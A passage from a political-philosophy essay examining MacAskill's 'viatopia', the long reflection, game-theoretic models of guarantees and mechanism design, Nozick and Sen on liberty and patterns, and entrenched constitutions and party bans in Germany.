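How serious this is depends on how strongly the institutions interact. Gaus cites the fieldwork of Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that changing one rule in an institution could lead to very different results. But some reforms are fairly independent. Cleaning the valley's stream will hardly affect its school, so the residents can safely follow Sen's advice about the stream.

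Viatopia offers another way to travel through a rugged landscape. MacAskill compares piecemeal reform to climbing the nearest hill. He would judge a position by what people can reach from it as well as by its own height. A society that scores 45 and can move easily in many directions may be a better place to stand than one that scores 60 and can change only by getting worse. Finding such a place takes less knowledge than Simmons's approach requires, because a traveller can see that a mountain pass leads to several peaks without knowing which is the highest. But she needs a rough idea of where the peaks are, just as the council stores seed because it expects its descendants to want to grow something. Mathers is therefore partly right. We cannot recognise a good position if we know nothing about possible destinations, though a rough idea of them may be enough.

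Wiens has a different worry, that the comparison with mountains takes a measure of altitude for granted and distracts us from asking how anyone could justify that measure. This is a problem for viatopia too. Real hikers agree about which way is up, but the farmer and the forest-lover have different maps, and a summit on one may be a pit on the other. Advising both to head for higher ground helps only where their maps agree.

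### How good is good enough

In a note to the essay, MacAskill defines viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. A best feasible outcome is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go from here, so there is only a one in ten thousand chance of doing better. The probabilities are those a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

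Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100. A society with an even chance of reaching 100 or 0 just qualifies as a viatopia, as does one certain to reach exactly 50. The second case is odd, because MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a near-best future is at least 90 per cent as good as the best, and that society has no chance of reaching one. For people who think value cannot be measured on this kind of scale, he offers an alternative test, which requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. Neither society would pass it.

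The threshold causes a further problem in a case from *Liberalism Forever*, in which Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that markets under democratic government are the best way to run even a distant future with transformative AI and large-scale space settlement. They imagine a society with two options. A small group with good morals could try to seize power, end democracy and steer society indefinitely. This would have a 20 per cent chance of success and, if it succeeded, would produce a society worth 50 per cent of the maximum, which counts as a viatopia. Alternatively, the society could keep its markets and democracy and be certain to reach 45 per cent, which does not count as one.

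If a failed seizure of power is worth nothing, the expected values are:

- seizing power: 0.2 × 50 = 10
- keeping democracy: 1 × 45 = 45

Democracy is four and a half times better in expectation, but only the seizure of power offers any chance of a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are not sure which option MacAskill's view supports, or whether that would change if democracy were certain to reach only 15 per cent, which is still more than 10 per cent.

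The definition determines which societies count as viatopias, but not how much to risk to reach one. Someone who wants to maximize expected value will keep democracy, while someone who wants to maximize the chance of reaching the threshold will back the coup. Lowering the threshold to 45 would settle this case, but the same problem would arise for a society certain to reach 44.

MacAskill would clearly not back the coup. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he begins his proposals for keeping humanity's options open with ways to prevent autocracy. His definition also lets people count a society's whole history as part of the outcome, so someone who thinks a dictator's seizure of power spoils everything that follows can deny that the result is near-best. But people who don't think so could accept the same definition and support the coup.

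Goldstein and Salib's own standard protects democracy less than it looks. They want whichever institutions will produce the most value on average. If a failed coup leaves behind a society worth x, the expected value of trying is 10 + 0.8x. That beats 45 only if x is more than 43.75, which is hard to believe. But it beats 15 if x is more than 6.25, so in their second case a liberal who applies this standard might have to support a coup whose failure would do only moderate damage. Oakeshott would not have to make this calculation, because he never based the authority of law on its results.

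Long-term liberalism may be one kind of viatopia, as Goldstein and Salib recognise. Simon had made a similar suggestion, that governments could prevent monopolies, tax harmful activities and let markets find a good future. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that even a perfectly efficient market guarantees only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and billions of people could still be poor in such a world. Simon agreed that redistribution would matter too. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, doubts that the present system could cope with explosive growth in AI, because AI might accelerate its worst parts, such as addictive products and organisations that seek power for its own sake. He would keep most of the system and add to it. Goldstein and Salib also expect big changes, for example to stop rich people from creating vast numbers of AI voters to buy elections, so the two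 sides are closer in practice than their theories suggest.

### The long reflection

MacAskill and Ord earlier proposed a long reflection, which MacAskill now treats as one possible version of viatopia. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then work out what the most flourishing society would be before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading to other stars. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposals for a reflection lasting centuries, tens of thousands of years or even a million years. MacAskill no longer thinks it has to be long, because superintelligent machines could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time.

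In the post excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, Hanson objects that irreversible change is a normal part of life. He argues that many people make similar small choices, which add up within a few decades to changes that would be enormously expensive to undo. No single person decided that cities should depend on cars, for example, but that dependence would now be very hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks such coordination would deserve the name "world government". His post also quotes a milder proposal for only the few binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Such rules might keep people alive while they reflected, but they would not stop the gradual changes Hanson describes.

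Making humanity safe might itself require the kind of decision that people were supposed to postpone. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker argues that eliminating the risk of nuclear war might take a global government or a single dominant power. People would then have to choose a political order before reflecting on it. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restrictions on physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. This is plausible, since new ways of living often provoke new moral arguments, and a society that had stopped changing would have fewer of them.

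Goldstein and Salib argue that the long reflection faces a dilemma. Liberal societies tend to grow, and growth changes them radically. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year becomes more than 360 times larger in two hundred years. If people are to spend those two centuries preparing for such a change, somebody will have to block even modest growth, perhaps by banning space settlement and AI development. If nobody blocks it, the long reflection seems to be what liberal societies have been doing for centuries, as people argue about what is valuable and revise their conclusions.

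Leaving the thinking to a superintelligent machine presents a similar choice. The machine might finish in an hour and reach conclusions that hardly anybody accepts. Forcing people to obey it would be illiberal, but if it could only argue its case like anyone else, it might have little effect.

A middle course is to let the economy grow and postpone only a few decisions that nobody could undo. MacAskill suggests banning settlement beyond the solar system until 2100. He calls this sort of rule "lock-out", because it fixes one thing now to keep many others open. He compares it to the United States Constitution, which locked in procedures that allow debate and change.

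He also proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should lapse after nineteen years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these came into force four years later. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

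Postponing a few decisions is much more compatible with a liberal society than trying to stop all change. Postponement would not satisfy Hanson, because ordinary irreversible changes would continue. Goldstein and Salib would also object to the ban on settlement, since they would rather give out property rights in space and let people trade them.

Expiry dates have their own problem because they don't treat every option alike. If a ban on felling lapses for a year and the farmers clear the forest, the next council cannot bring it back. A council that wants to keep the choice open has to renew the ban every time it expires, and after two hundred years of renewals the forest-lovers will have the forest they wanted.

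### Whether a good position is neutral

In his notes, MacAskill connects liberal neutrality with piecemeal reform, not with viatopia. The conditions he lists are not equally useful to everyone. Nearly everyone has reason to want less war and a lower risk of catastrophe, but abundance is more divisive. Monks who have taken a vow of poverty need little of it, and they may find it harder to recruit novices in a rich society. More options can also destroy a way of life, as with a clan whose forest would disappear once every heir had the right to sell his share.

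Reflection is the hardest item on the list to defend as neutral. MacAskill says that some religious believers would find it abhorrent even to consider that their faith might be wrong, and that future technology might let people shield themselves from such thoughts. He sees this resistance to reflection as an obstacle to a near-best future, but the believers might see it as central to being faithful.

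The state could still have a neutral reason for seeking abundance, because wealth helps with most plans, even if a few people have no use for it. Encouraging people to want to reflect is different. MacAskill wants people to reflect partly because he thinks we have a lot of moral progress to make and their present values are probably mistaken. A state that acted for this reason would be trying to change its citizens' conceptions of the good, even if it had no particular replacement in mind. Schliesser's complaint on behalf of people who think they already know how to live applies here too. The state could just protect everyone's freedom to reflect, but this might achieve little because, as MacAskill points out, few people now put much time or money into moral reflection.

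Wei Dai, another commenter on the essay, doubts that anyone knows how to make better arguments win, since people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He also thinks that most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well, and that people often adopt moral views to gain status. He thinks we would need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that was convincing enough for everyone to accept. Without one, a society can give every side a fair hearing, which is neutral but may reward whoever speaks best. Or it can appoint someone to judge the arguments, but people who distrust the judge will have no reason to accept the result.

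The hope that the best views will win also separates MacAskill from Nozick. MacAskill lists Nozick's framework of many communities as a possible viatopia, alongside his own "morally exploratory world", in which people's free choices lead the best societies to win out over time. MacAskill's world would fail in its main purpose if the worst communities won, whereas Nozick's framework could succeed even if no community outgrew the others, as long as people were free to join and leave.

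Keeping options open also disadvantages people who want to use one of them now. While the council waits to learn what old forests are worth, the farmer cannot plough, and he may die before it decides, in which case the order to wait will have had the same effect on him as an order to keep the trees.

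## Whether a guarantee must contain a goal and a ruler

According to the first two steps of the numbered argument, whatever reliably produces a result must prevent or correct departures from it and must contain a specification of it. Game theorists have a simple model for testing this claim on any arrangement, whether it relies on a warden or, as in Rawls's cake-cutting example, on the self-interest of the person cutting.

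### What a group can bring about

A game form consists of players, a list of options for each, and a function that assigns an outcome to every combination of choices. In an election, for example, the players are the voters, the options are the ways of filling in a ballot, and the function is the rule for turning ballots into a winner. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) warns against confusing a game form with a game, which also includes what the players want. Because a game form leaves that out, it suits the study of guarantees that must hold whatever people choose.

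A group is effective for a set of outcomes if its members can make sure the outcome falls within that set, whatever everyone else does. Suppose sixty of a hundred voters act together, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The sixty are effective for the victory of any candidate they choose, while the other forty can't guarantee or prevent anyone's victory. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) traces this way of describing power to Rosenthal in 1972 and Moulin and Peleg in 1982.

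*Beyond Ability* (2026) defines a group as able to enforce a set of outcomes X if it has a joint choice s such that, for every choice t by the other players, the outcome o(s, t) lies in X. A group that can enforce X can also enforce any larger set containing X, so loosening an aim never makes it harder to secure.

An arrangement guarantees X if every combination of the players' choices leads into X. Even if all the players act together, they cannot avoid X, because they can only pick one of those combinations. Conversely, if any combination led outside X, the players could all agree to choose it. So an arrangement strictly guarantees X exactly when the players cannot avoid X even by unanimous agreement. People usually want a guarantee to protect them from their opponents, but it would bind them equally if they changed their own minds.

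*Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* (2017) includes the limiting case of a group with no members, which by convention is effective only for the set of all possible outcomes. Nobody has to act to secure what will happen anyway, so guaranteeing a result means removing every alternative to it.

If the warden is one of the players and might take a bribe, some combination of choices ends with the trees cut down, so there is no guarantee. We can say he guarantees the forest only if we leave him out of the list of players and treat his conduct as a fixed part of the rules. A guarantee that people enforce therefore holds against some people's choices on the assumption that others will do their jobs. Alexander's king has the same weakness, because he depends on his generals.

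### Three owners and three plots

Suppose three people each own one plot of the old forest, and each can keep it or clear it. There are eight combinations of choices: one in which nobody clears, three in which exactly one owner does, three in which exactly two do, and one in which all three do. If the valley's residents want at least two plots to remain standing, the four combinations in which at most one owner clears meet that aim, and the other four miss it. With no rule in place, any two owners can secure the aim by keeping their trees or defeat it by clearing them, but one owner alone can do neither.

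The council might try one of three measures. It could ban a second clearing, so that once one owner has cleared a plot, a warden stops the others. If several apply at once, the council draws lots. It could pay owners to keep their trees. Or it could ban a second clearing unless all three owners want to clear.

| Arrangement | Combinations that meet the aim | Who can defeat the aim | Whom it overrules |
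|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 of 8 | any two owners | nobody |
| Payment for keeping | 4 of 8 | any two owners | no owner |
| Ban that unanimity can lift | 7 of 8 | all three together | one owner, if exactly two want to clear |
| Ban on a second clearing | 8 of 8 | nobody | one owner if two want to clear, two if all three do |

Only the plain ban guarantees the aim. The payment is the sort of promotion without force that Raz recommends, but it stops working once timber prices make clearing worth more than the council pays. The owners can still choose any of the eight combinations, and the payment changes only which one they prefer. It overrules no owner, though taxpayers have to fund it.

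The ban that the owners can lift only by unanimous agreement comes very close to a guarantee, because any single owner can secure the aim by refusing to agree. But this requires more than one owner. If a timber company buys all three plots, it can lift the ban by itself.

The plain ban would survive the sale. It would also overrule the owners when all three wanted to clear, so it must then serve somebody outside the model. That might be a family whose house would slide down the hill without the roots, or the council's founders, who died a century ago and loved old trees. If the ban is there for the family, it protects them from harm, but if it is there only because of the founders' taste, it rules the owners by imposing the founders' end on them. The game form is the same in both cases, because it represents what the ban does but not why anyone imposed it. We can therefore use the model to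 determine whether an arrangement guarantees a result, but not whether the arrangement counts as rule, as step 3 claims.

### Results that depend on what people want

The payment is a simple example of what economists call mechanism design. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) describes it as the engineering side of economic theory. The designer starts with a social goal and looks for an institution that will reach it while the people involved pursue goals of their own. A government that knows the best outcome can pass a law requiring it, but usually it doesn't know, because the best outcome depends on what citizens want, and they may have reasons to lie about that.

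In Maskin's example, an energy authority has to choose one source of energy for Alice and Bob. Alice cares most about convenience and Bob about safety. Their rankings also depend on how much they care about the future.

| | Alice, from best to worst | Bob, from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| State 1: they care mostly about the present | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas |
| State 2: they care a lot about the future | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

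The authority wants a source that both of them rank first or second, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Alice and Bob know which state they are in, but the authority does not. Suppose it asks them, and tosses a coin if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always says "state 2". Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always says "state 1". The authority therefore always tosses the coin, and makes the right choice only half the time.

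The authority does much better if it lets Alice choose a row of the following table while Bob chooses a column.

| | Bob chooses Left | Bob chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses Top | oil | coal |
| Alice chooses Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does. Alice can work this out, so she chooses Top and they get oil. In state 2, Bottom is better for Alice whatever Bob does, so Bob chooses Right and they get gas. The authority gets the outcome it wanted in both states without having to know which one it was in. Maskin says a mechanism implements a goal when, in every state, its equilibrium outcomes are exactly the ones the goal prescribes. An equilibrium here is a combination of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

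This is weaker than a strict guarantee, since Alice and Bob are free to end up with coal. They avoid it only because of what they want, and their wants could change in a way the authority had not considered. Suppose Alice comes to rank the sources coal, gas, oil, nuclear, while Bob ranks them nuclear, gas, coal, oil. Both would be reasonably happy with gas. But Top is now better for Alice whatever Bob does, and Bob's best reply to Top is Right, so they get coal, Bob's third choice.

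Maskin and Sjöström (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, point out that a goal is easier to implement when fewer states of the world are possible. A designer who knows her neighbours well may be able to list everything they are likely to want next year, but nobody can do this for the people who will live in the valley two hundred years from now. A mechanism's success today is therefore little evidence about whether those people will have a forest.

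Some goals cannot be implemented even when the designer has a complete list of states. Maskin proved that a goal is implementable only if it is monotonic, which means that an outcome that is right in one state must stay right in any other state where it has not fallen below any alternative in anybody's ranking. He gives a variation of the energy example in which the authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2, although neither Alice nor Bob likes oil any less in state 2. The choices that produced oil in state 1 are still an equilibrium in state 2, so no mechanism can implement this goal. With three or more people, any monotonic goal is implementable if it also accepts every outcome that all of them, or all but one, rank first. This is easier with three people than with two because, when one departs from the plan, the behaviour of the others shows who it was.

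Maskin and Sjöström add that the mechanisms behind the most general results sometimes rely on threats of very bad outcomes, such as the destruction of valuable goods. These threats no longer work if people can renegotiate instead of carrying them out. A council that threatened to burn the valley's grain if anybody lied about timber prices would have the same problem, because even after a lie everyone would rather keep the grain.

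### A thermostat, a wall and a bowl

A mechanism designer starts with a goal, but the goal need not appear anywhere in the finished mechanism. Alice and Bob see a table with four energy sources in it, and they aren't told that the authority hopes for oil or gas. So the claim in step 2 that a mechanism must contain a specification of the result needs clarifying.

A thermostat contains a goal in the plainest sense. It has a setting, say 20 degrees, and turns the heating on or off by comparing the room's temperature with that setting. We can read the setting and change it without altering anything else. A wall around a field keeps sheep in without comparing anything. A marble in a bowl settles at the lowest point and rolls back there after a nudge. The bowl has no setting, though anyone who knew its shape could work out where the marble would stop.

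The argument depends on step 2 meaning that somebody must have chosen the result in advance, because a destination is by definition something that people choose in advance. Read that way, step 2 is false. A cliff could keep loggers away from a grove for a thousand years without anybody having decided to save it. Step 2 is true if it means only that someone who fully understood a mechanism could work out the result from it, but then it is nearly trivial. Every game form includes a function from choices to outcomes, so every arrangement specifies its possible outcomes in this sense, even a lottery or a free-for-all.

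Step 1 also needs correcting, because only a strict guarantee has to rule out departures from the result, as the cliff does. A weaker guarantee can leave them possible, since nobody would stop the greedy man with the cake from cutting uneven slices.

Something like a bowl could perhaps hold a society in place. In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick says someone should investigate whether an invisible-hand process might bring people back to a pattern whenever they strayed from it. In the valley, visitors might pay more to walk among old trees as old trees became rarer. Each clearing would then make the next less tempting, and the forest might settle at a size nobody had picked. But rarity could also raise the price of old timber. If that effect were stronger, each clearing would make the next more tempting, and the last trees would be cut down fastest.

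A council could also protect a forest without patrols by setting a tax on felling that doubled after every clearing, but it would still be steering owners towards a result it had chosen. Similarly, if people built a fence to save the trees and then died, there would no longer be a ruler, but the fence would still stop farmers for the builders' purpose. The farmers would still be living under rule by an end. Doing without a warden does not by itself free them, and may even leave them worse off, since they could have argued with a warden. If they can pull the fence down, it was never a strict guarantee.

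### How much a guarantee forbids

The three plots give a rough measure of how much rule different aims require. Each owner chooses to clear in four of the eight combinations, which makes twelve choices to clear. We can count how many of those twelve a rule would have to block for each aim.

| What the rule requires | Combinations that already comply | Choices to clear that it blocks, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
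| Nothing | 8 | 0 |
| At least one plot standing | 7 | 1 |
| At least two plots standing | 4 | 5 |
| Two particular plots standing | 2 | 8 |
| All three plots standing | 1 | 12 |

The fewer outcomes a rule permits, the more choices it has to block. Requiring that two particular plots be saved blocks eight choices, while requiring only that at least two be saved blocks five. The people who want to walk among old trees could accept the looser rule, but a family whose ancestors planted one of the plots might not.

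The difference may be much larger than these counts suggest, because the combinations are not equally likely. Suppose each owner independently has a one in ten chance of wanting to clear. A ban on all clearing would then overrule 0.3 owners on average, while a ban on a second clearing would overrule only 0.029, about a tenth as many, because two owners would rarely both want to clear.

How far a guarantee rules people therefore depends on what they want as well as on the size of the permitted set. A ban on poisoning the valley's only well removes an option, but hardly anybody would have taken it. A council that knew what its descendants would want could set a very narrow aim and still overrule almost nobody. When it doesn't know, it can reduce the risk of ruling them by permitting more outcomes. This is the formal case for securing a good position instead of a destination. The approach has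 limits, because a position that people cannot leave still blocks some of their choices.

### Wilt Chamberlain's quarter of a million

Nozick's most famous argument is about how hard it is to keep people to a pattern of distribution over time. He asks the reader to suppose that a society has achieved the reader's favourite distribution of wealth, perhaps equal shares. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. Over the season, a million people happily drop their 25 cents into a box with his name on it, and he ends up with $250,000, more than anybody else has.

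This has destroyed D1, but Nozick thinks nobody has grounds to complain. The fans were entitled to their money under D1 and chose to spend some of it on basketball, and everybody else still has what D1 gave them. To preserve D1, the government would have to stop people from paying Chamberlain or keep taking the money back. Nozick concludes that no pattern of this kind can last without continuous interference in people's lives. He thinks it unrealistic to expect everyone to preserve it voluntarily, because they would all have to want the pattern more than anything else, know which of their actions would upset it, and coordinate those actions with strangers.

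Nozick is clearly right about exact patterns of distribution. If equality has to hold at every moment, even a birthday present upsets it. He is more cautious about loose patterns, admitting that some very weak ones might survive. He conjectures that any pattern is either unstable or one that free exchange would satisfy anyway.

Many loose patterns are unstable in Nozick's sense, but a government can maintain them with an annual tax. Suppose Chamberlain and each of the million fans began with $10,000, and each fan paid him 25 cents to see one game. Chamberlain now has $260,000 and each fan has $9,999.75. If the law says that nobody may end the year with more than ten times the average, he may keep $100,000 and owes $160,000 in tax, enough to give each fan 16 cents. The government never has to interfere with ticket sales, and only Chamberlain gets a bill. Exact equality would require the government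 to take all his earnings, and then he might not bother to play.

Nozick would not accept this, since he counts periodic taking as interference too. If there is a limit on how long people may keep what others give them, he asks, why let them keep it at all? A reasonable answer is that people can plan around an annual tax they know about in advance, and Chamberlain still ends up $90,000 richer for playing. But Nozick also holds that taxing earnings from labour is on a par with forced labour, because taking the earnings from some hours of work is like taking the hours themselves. A lower tax makes that objection less serious but does not answer it.

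Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) replies that the real Chamberlain earned his fortune, an estimated $10 million, under property rights that already included a duty to pay whatever taxes the legislature set. His earnings also depended on other details of those rights. If today's intellectual property laws had existed in 1891, James Naismith could have patented basketball and copyrighted its rules. Under the rules of college sport, Chamberlain could not have profited from playing, though his coaches might have earned a fortune. According to the essay, Nozick gives no coherent reason for treating taxation as the only unjust part of the system.

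Nozick's reason would have to come from his theory of rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he thinks people have moral rights before there is any state or social contract, and that these rights limit what a state may do. If they include full ownership of one's earnings, Chamberlain's tax bill wrongs him even though the law has always required it. But the basketball story doesn't show that people have such a right, because it assumes that D1 gave the fans money they could pass on untaxed. A supporter of D1 could say that it gave them money subject to tax. Nozick accepts in a footnote that a theory might accommodate his point if its background institutions keep shares within certain limits, though he adds that those limits would need a justification.

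The story therefore shows less than it seems to. Holding people to an exact pattern requires constant interference, but a loose pattern requires only occasional interference, and whether that is unjust depends on what people owned in the first place.

### Two readers and one book

The weak Pareto principle requires only that society never choose one outcome when everybody prefers another. This is a much weaker pattern than any distribution of wealth, yet Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that it can conflict with even a tiny amount of individual liberty.

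His example involves two men, whom Econlib calls Mr Prude and Mr Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, perhaps because it might do Prude good, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

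Society then tries to rank the three possibilities:

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's own business. He prefers nobody, so nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it.
2. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's own business. He prefers to read it, so Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it.
3. Both men would rather Prude read the book than Lewd, so Prude reading it ranks above Lewd reading it.

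The ranking goes round in a circle. Whichever possibility society chooses, there is another that it ranks higher.

Sen proved that this problem is general, as Geist (2009) explains in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. If a rule must apply to every possible set of rankings, respect every unanimous preference, and give just two people the final say over one pair of alternatives each, it will sometimes leave society without a best choice.

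One response is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives, which Carlsmith would call meddling preferences. Prude's wish to keep the book from Lewd would then not count, and the circle would disappear. Geist points out that reasons for preferences are hard to observe. Prude may be nosy, or he may worry about how Lewd will behave after reading the book.

Nozick thinks Sen misunderstood rights by treating them as a say in how society ranks the alternatives. On his view, people fix certain features of the world when they exercise their rights, and society may choose only among what is left. If Nozick has a right to live in Massachusetts and moves there, society may not rank the possibilities in which he lives in New York. In the case of the book, once Prude declines to read it and Lewd picks it up, society has nothing left to decide, so no circular ranking arises.

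This removes the contradiction, but both men would still have preferred Prude to read the book. Nozick's idea led other theorists to describe rights as game forms, in which having a right means having certain options open to you. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, report that several natural versions of Sen's result reappear in this framework. Accepting Nozick's solution therefore means accepting that free people will sometimes end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another. Nozick is content with this, and thinks Sen's result supports his own conclusion that holding people to a pattern requires continuous interference to stop them from choosing to depart from it.

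Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, calls these rights alienable and reports that they are consistent with Sen's other conditions. Geist applies the idea to the two readers. If both men insist on their rights, Lewd gets the book, which is what Prude likes least. If Prude waives his right not to read it, society can choose the outcome in which he reads it. He prefers that to Lewd reading it, so he has a selfish reason to waive his right.

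Waiving is an attractive solution because both men end up better off and nobody has forced them into it. But once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather leave it unread, which is the outcome he likes best. If Lewd expects this, he won't agree to the deal unless somebody can hold Prude to it. That would mean forcing a man to read a novel he hates, though only because he agreed to it. A community of people who keep their promises would not need this enforcement, but then the result depends on what its members are like, as it did with the greedy man and his cake.

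The economist M. J. Farrell suggested in 1976 that society should not rank private matters. It would group together possibilities that differ only in somebody's private affairs and choose between the groups, leaving individuals to settle the rest. As Gotoh and colleagues note, Farrell admitted that people would fight over how large the groups should be, because larger groups leave more to individuals. In the valley, the three owners might say that each plot is a private matter, so the council has nothing to choose. Their neighbours might answer that everybody has an interest in how many plots are left standing, though not in which ones. A ban on a second clearing fits the neighbours' view exactly. Game theory can't settle whose view is right, because the dispute is about which choices belong to whom, and a game form takes that as given.

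## Whether protecting liberal institutions is itself the fixing of an end

Suppose the people of the valley agree which choices belong to whom. Each family controls its own land, every adult has a vote, and no church runs the council. They like these rules so much that they forbid any later council to change them. One resident, who believes that a good community lives under a priest, complains that his neighbours have fixed a destination and will hold everyone to it, which liberals say nobody should do. If he is right, liberals who refuse to impose a forest on the farmers have no objection to ruling people by an end and just prefer a different one.

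### Rules that no majority can change

Lawyers call a rule entrenched if it is harder to change than an ordinary law. Germany's parliament can amend most of the country's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, with two-thirds majorities in both chambers, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. But Article 79(3) forbids amendments that would abolish the federal system or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, whatever the majority. The drafters remembered March 1933, when the Reichstag gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it. The vote reached the two-thirds majority that the old constitution required, but only after the police had arrested Communist deputies and stormtroopers had filled the building.

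Even Article 79(3) may not be a strict guarantee. Under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses once the German people freely adopt a new constitution, and lawyers disagree about whether a new one would have to keep the principles that Article 79(3) protects. A clause also cannot stop an army whose officers decide to ignore it.

The practice is very old. *The Semi-Future Democracy* (Santos Campos 2024) begins with the oldest surviving Greek law on stone, from the city of Dreros, which barred anyone who had held the office of *kosmos* from holding it again for ten years. The citizens wanted this limit on how long one man could rule to last, so they carved it in stone.

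People can entrench bad rules as easily as good ones. The United States Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. In 1861, Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently denied it the power to abolish slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it. So the priest's supporter is right that entrenchment is not liberal in itself. Defenders of entrenchment have to show that what they protect differs in a relevant way from slavery or a forest.

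### Tolerating people who would end toleration

The German jurist Karl Loewenstein, who had emigrated to the United States, popularised the term "militant democracy" in two articles of 1937. He thought fascism was more a technique for winning power than a set of ideas, and that it worked because democracies let their enemies use free speech and elections against them. He surveyed the laws that European states had passed in response, such as bans on private armies, political uniforms and subversive parties. He wanted democracies to defend themselves even if that meant violating their own fundamental principles.

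Popper warned in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that if a society tolerates even people who are determined to destroy tolerance, they may succeed. He thought it would be most unwise to suppress intolerant ideas while argument and public opinion could keep them in check, though people often quote this "paradox of tolerance" as a reason to silence bigots. He wanted to keep the right to use force in case the followers of such ideas refused to argue and answered with fists or pistols.

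Rawls gave a more exact rule in *A Theory of Justice*. An intolerant sect has no right to complain if others refuse to tolerate it, because people can complain only about violations of principles they accept themselves. But others may restrict the sect's freedom only if they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security, or that of the institutions of liberty, is in danger. Rawls hoped that a weak sect living under just institutions would gradually come to value the freedom it enjoyed.

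German law started out much harsher than Rawls's rule and has moved closer to it. Article 21 of the Basic Law allows the Federal Constitutional Court to ban a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order.

| Year | Party | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Socialist Reich Party, a successor to the Nazi party | banned it |
| 1956 | Communist Party of Germany | banned it, holding that a party need not have any prospect of success |
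| 2003 | National Democratic Party (NPD) | stopped the case because the state had informants among the party's leaders |
| 2017 | NPD | found its aims unconstitutional but refused a ban, because it was too weak to achieve them |
| 2024 | NPD, by then called Die Heimat | excluded it from state funding for six years |

The Communists had won only 2.2 per cent of the vote in 1953, so they would probably not have been banned under the 2017 test. The newer test is fairer to harmless fringe parties, but it means the court cannot ban a party until it is strong enough to be dangerous, and by then millions of people may be voting for it.

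Germany now faces this problem with the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that came second in the 2025 federal election. n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reports that at least 1,051 lawyers want proceedings to ban the party to begin at once, because they think its policies violate human dignity and democracy. But in a May 2026 poll cited in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47 per cent opposed a ban and 38 per cent supported one. The defence minister Boris Pistorius and the state premier Cem Özdemir are calling for proceedings but do not expect the court to ban the whole party, according to n-tv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026). In December 2026, Rhein-Zeitung's *Rückt ein AfD-Verbotsverfahren näher?* (2026) reported that a working group of the federal government and the states would first collect evidence.

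A ban on parties that threaten liberal institutions need not favour one conception of the good. Rawls's rule would permit a party that campaigns for piety, old forests or fewer immigrants without trying to abolish elections. But whoever decides when the danger is real may have their own reasons for wanting the party gone.

### Who guards the boundaries

If every family in the valley may do as it likes on its own land, somebody must be strong enough to stop the strongest family from taking everyone else's. Carlsmith accepts in *Being nicer than Clippy* that liberalism needs hard power against those who will not respect other people's boundaries. Without a warden who holds that power, the residents are at the mercy of the biggest landowner. But anyone who wants to rule the valley will first try to become the warden, and the residents would then be at the mercy of whoever succeeds.

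German party bans raise the same difficulty. Only the Bundestag, the Bundesrat and the federal government can ask the court to ban a national party, and the AfD's competitors have a majority in all three. In a press statement, *Maßstäbe für ein AfD-Verbot* (2026), the AfD politician Stefan Möller attributed the calls for a ban to nervousness about his party's success. That explanation suits him, but a party's rivals do gain when it disappears. Germany reduces the risk by leaving the decision to judges and requiring six of the eight to agree.

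That makes the court itself worth capturing, so in December 2024 parliament wrote the court's basic structure, including the judges' single twelve-year terms, into the Basic Law, where an ordinary majority can't change it. An ordinary majority can still change the rule that a new judge needs a two-thirds vote, and however many safeguards Germany adds, someone will always have power over the last one.

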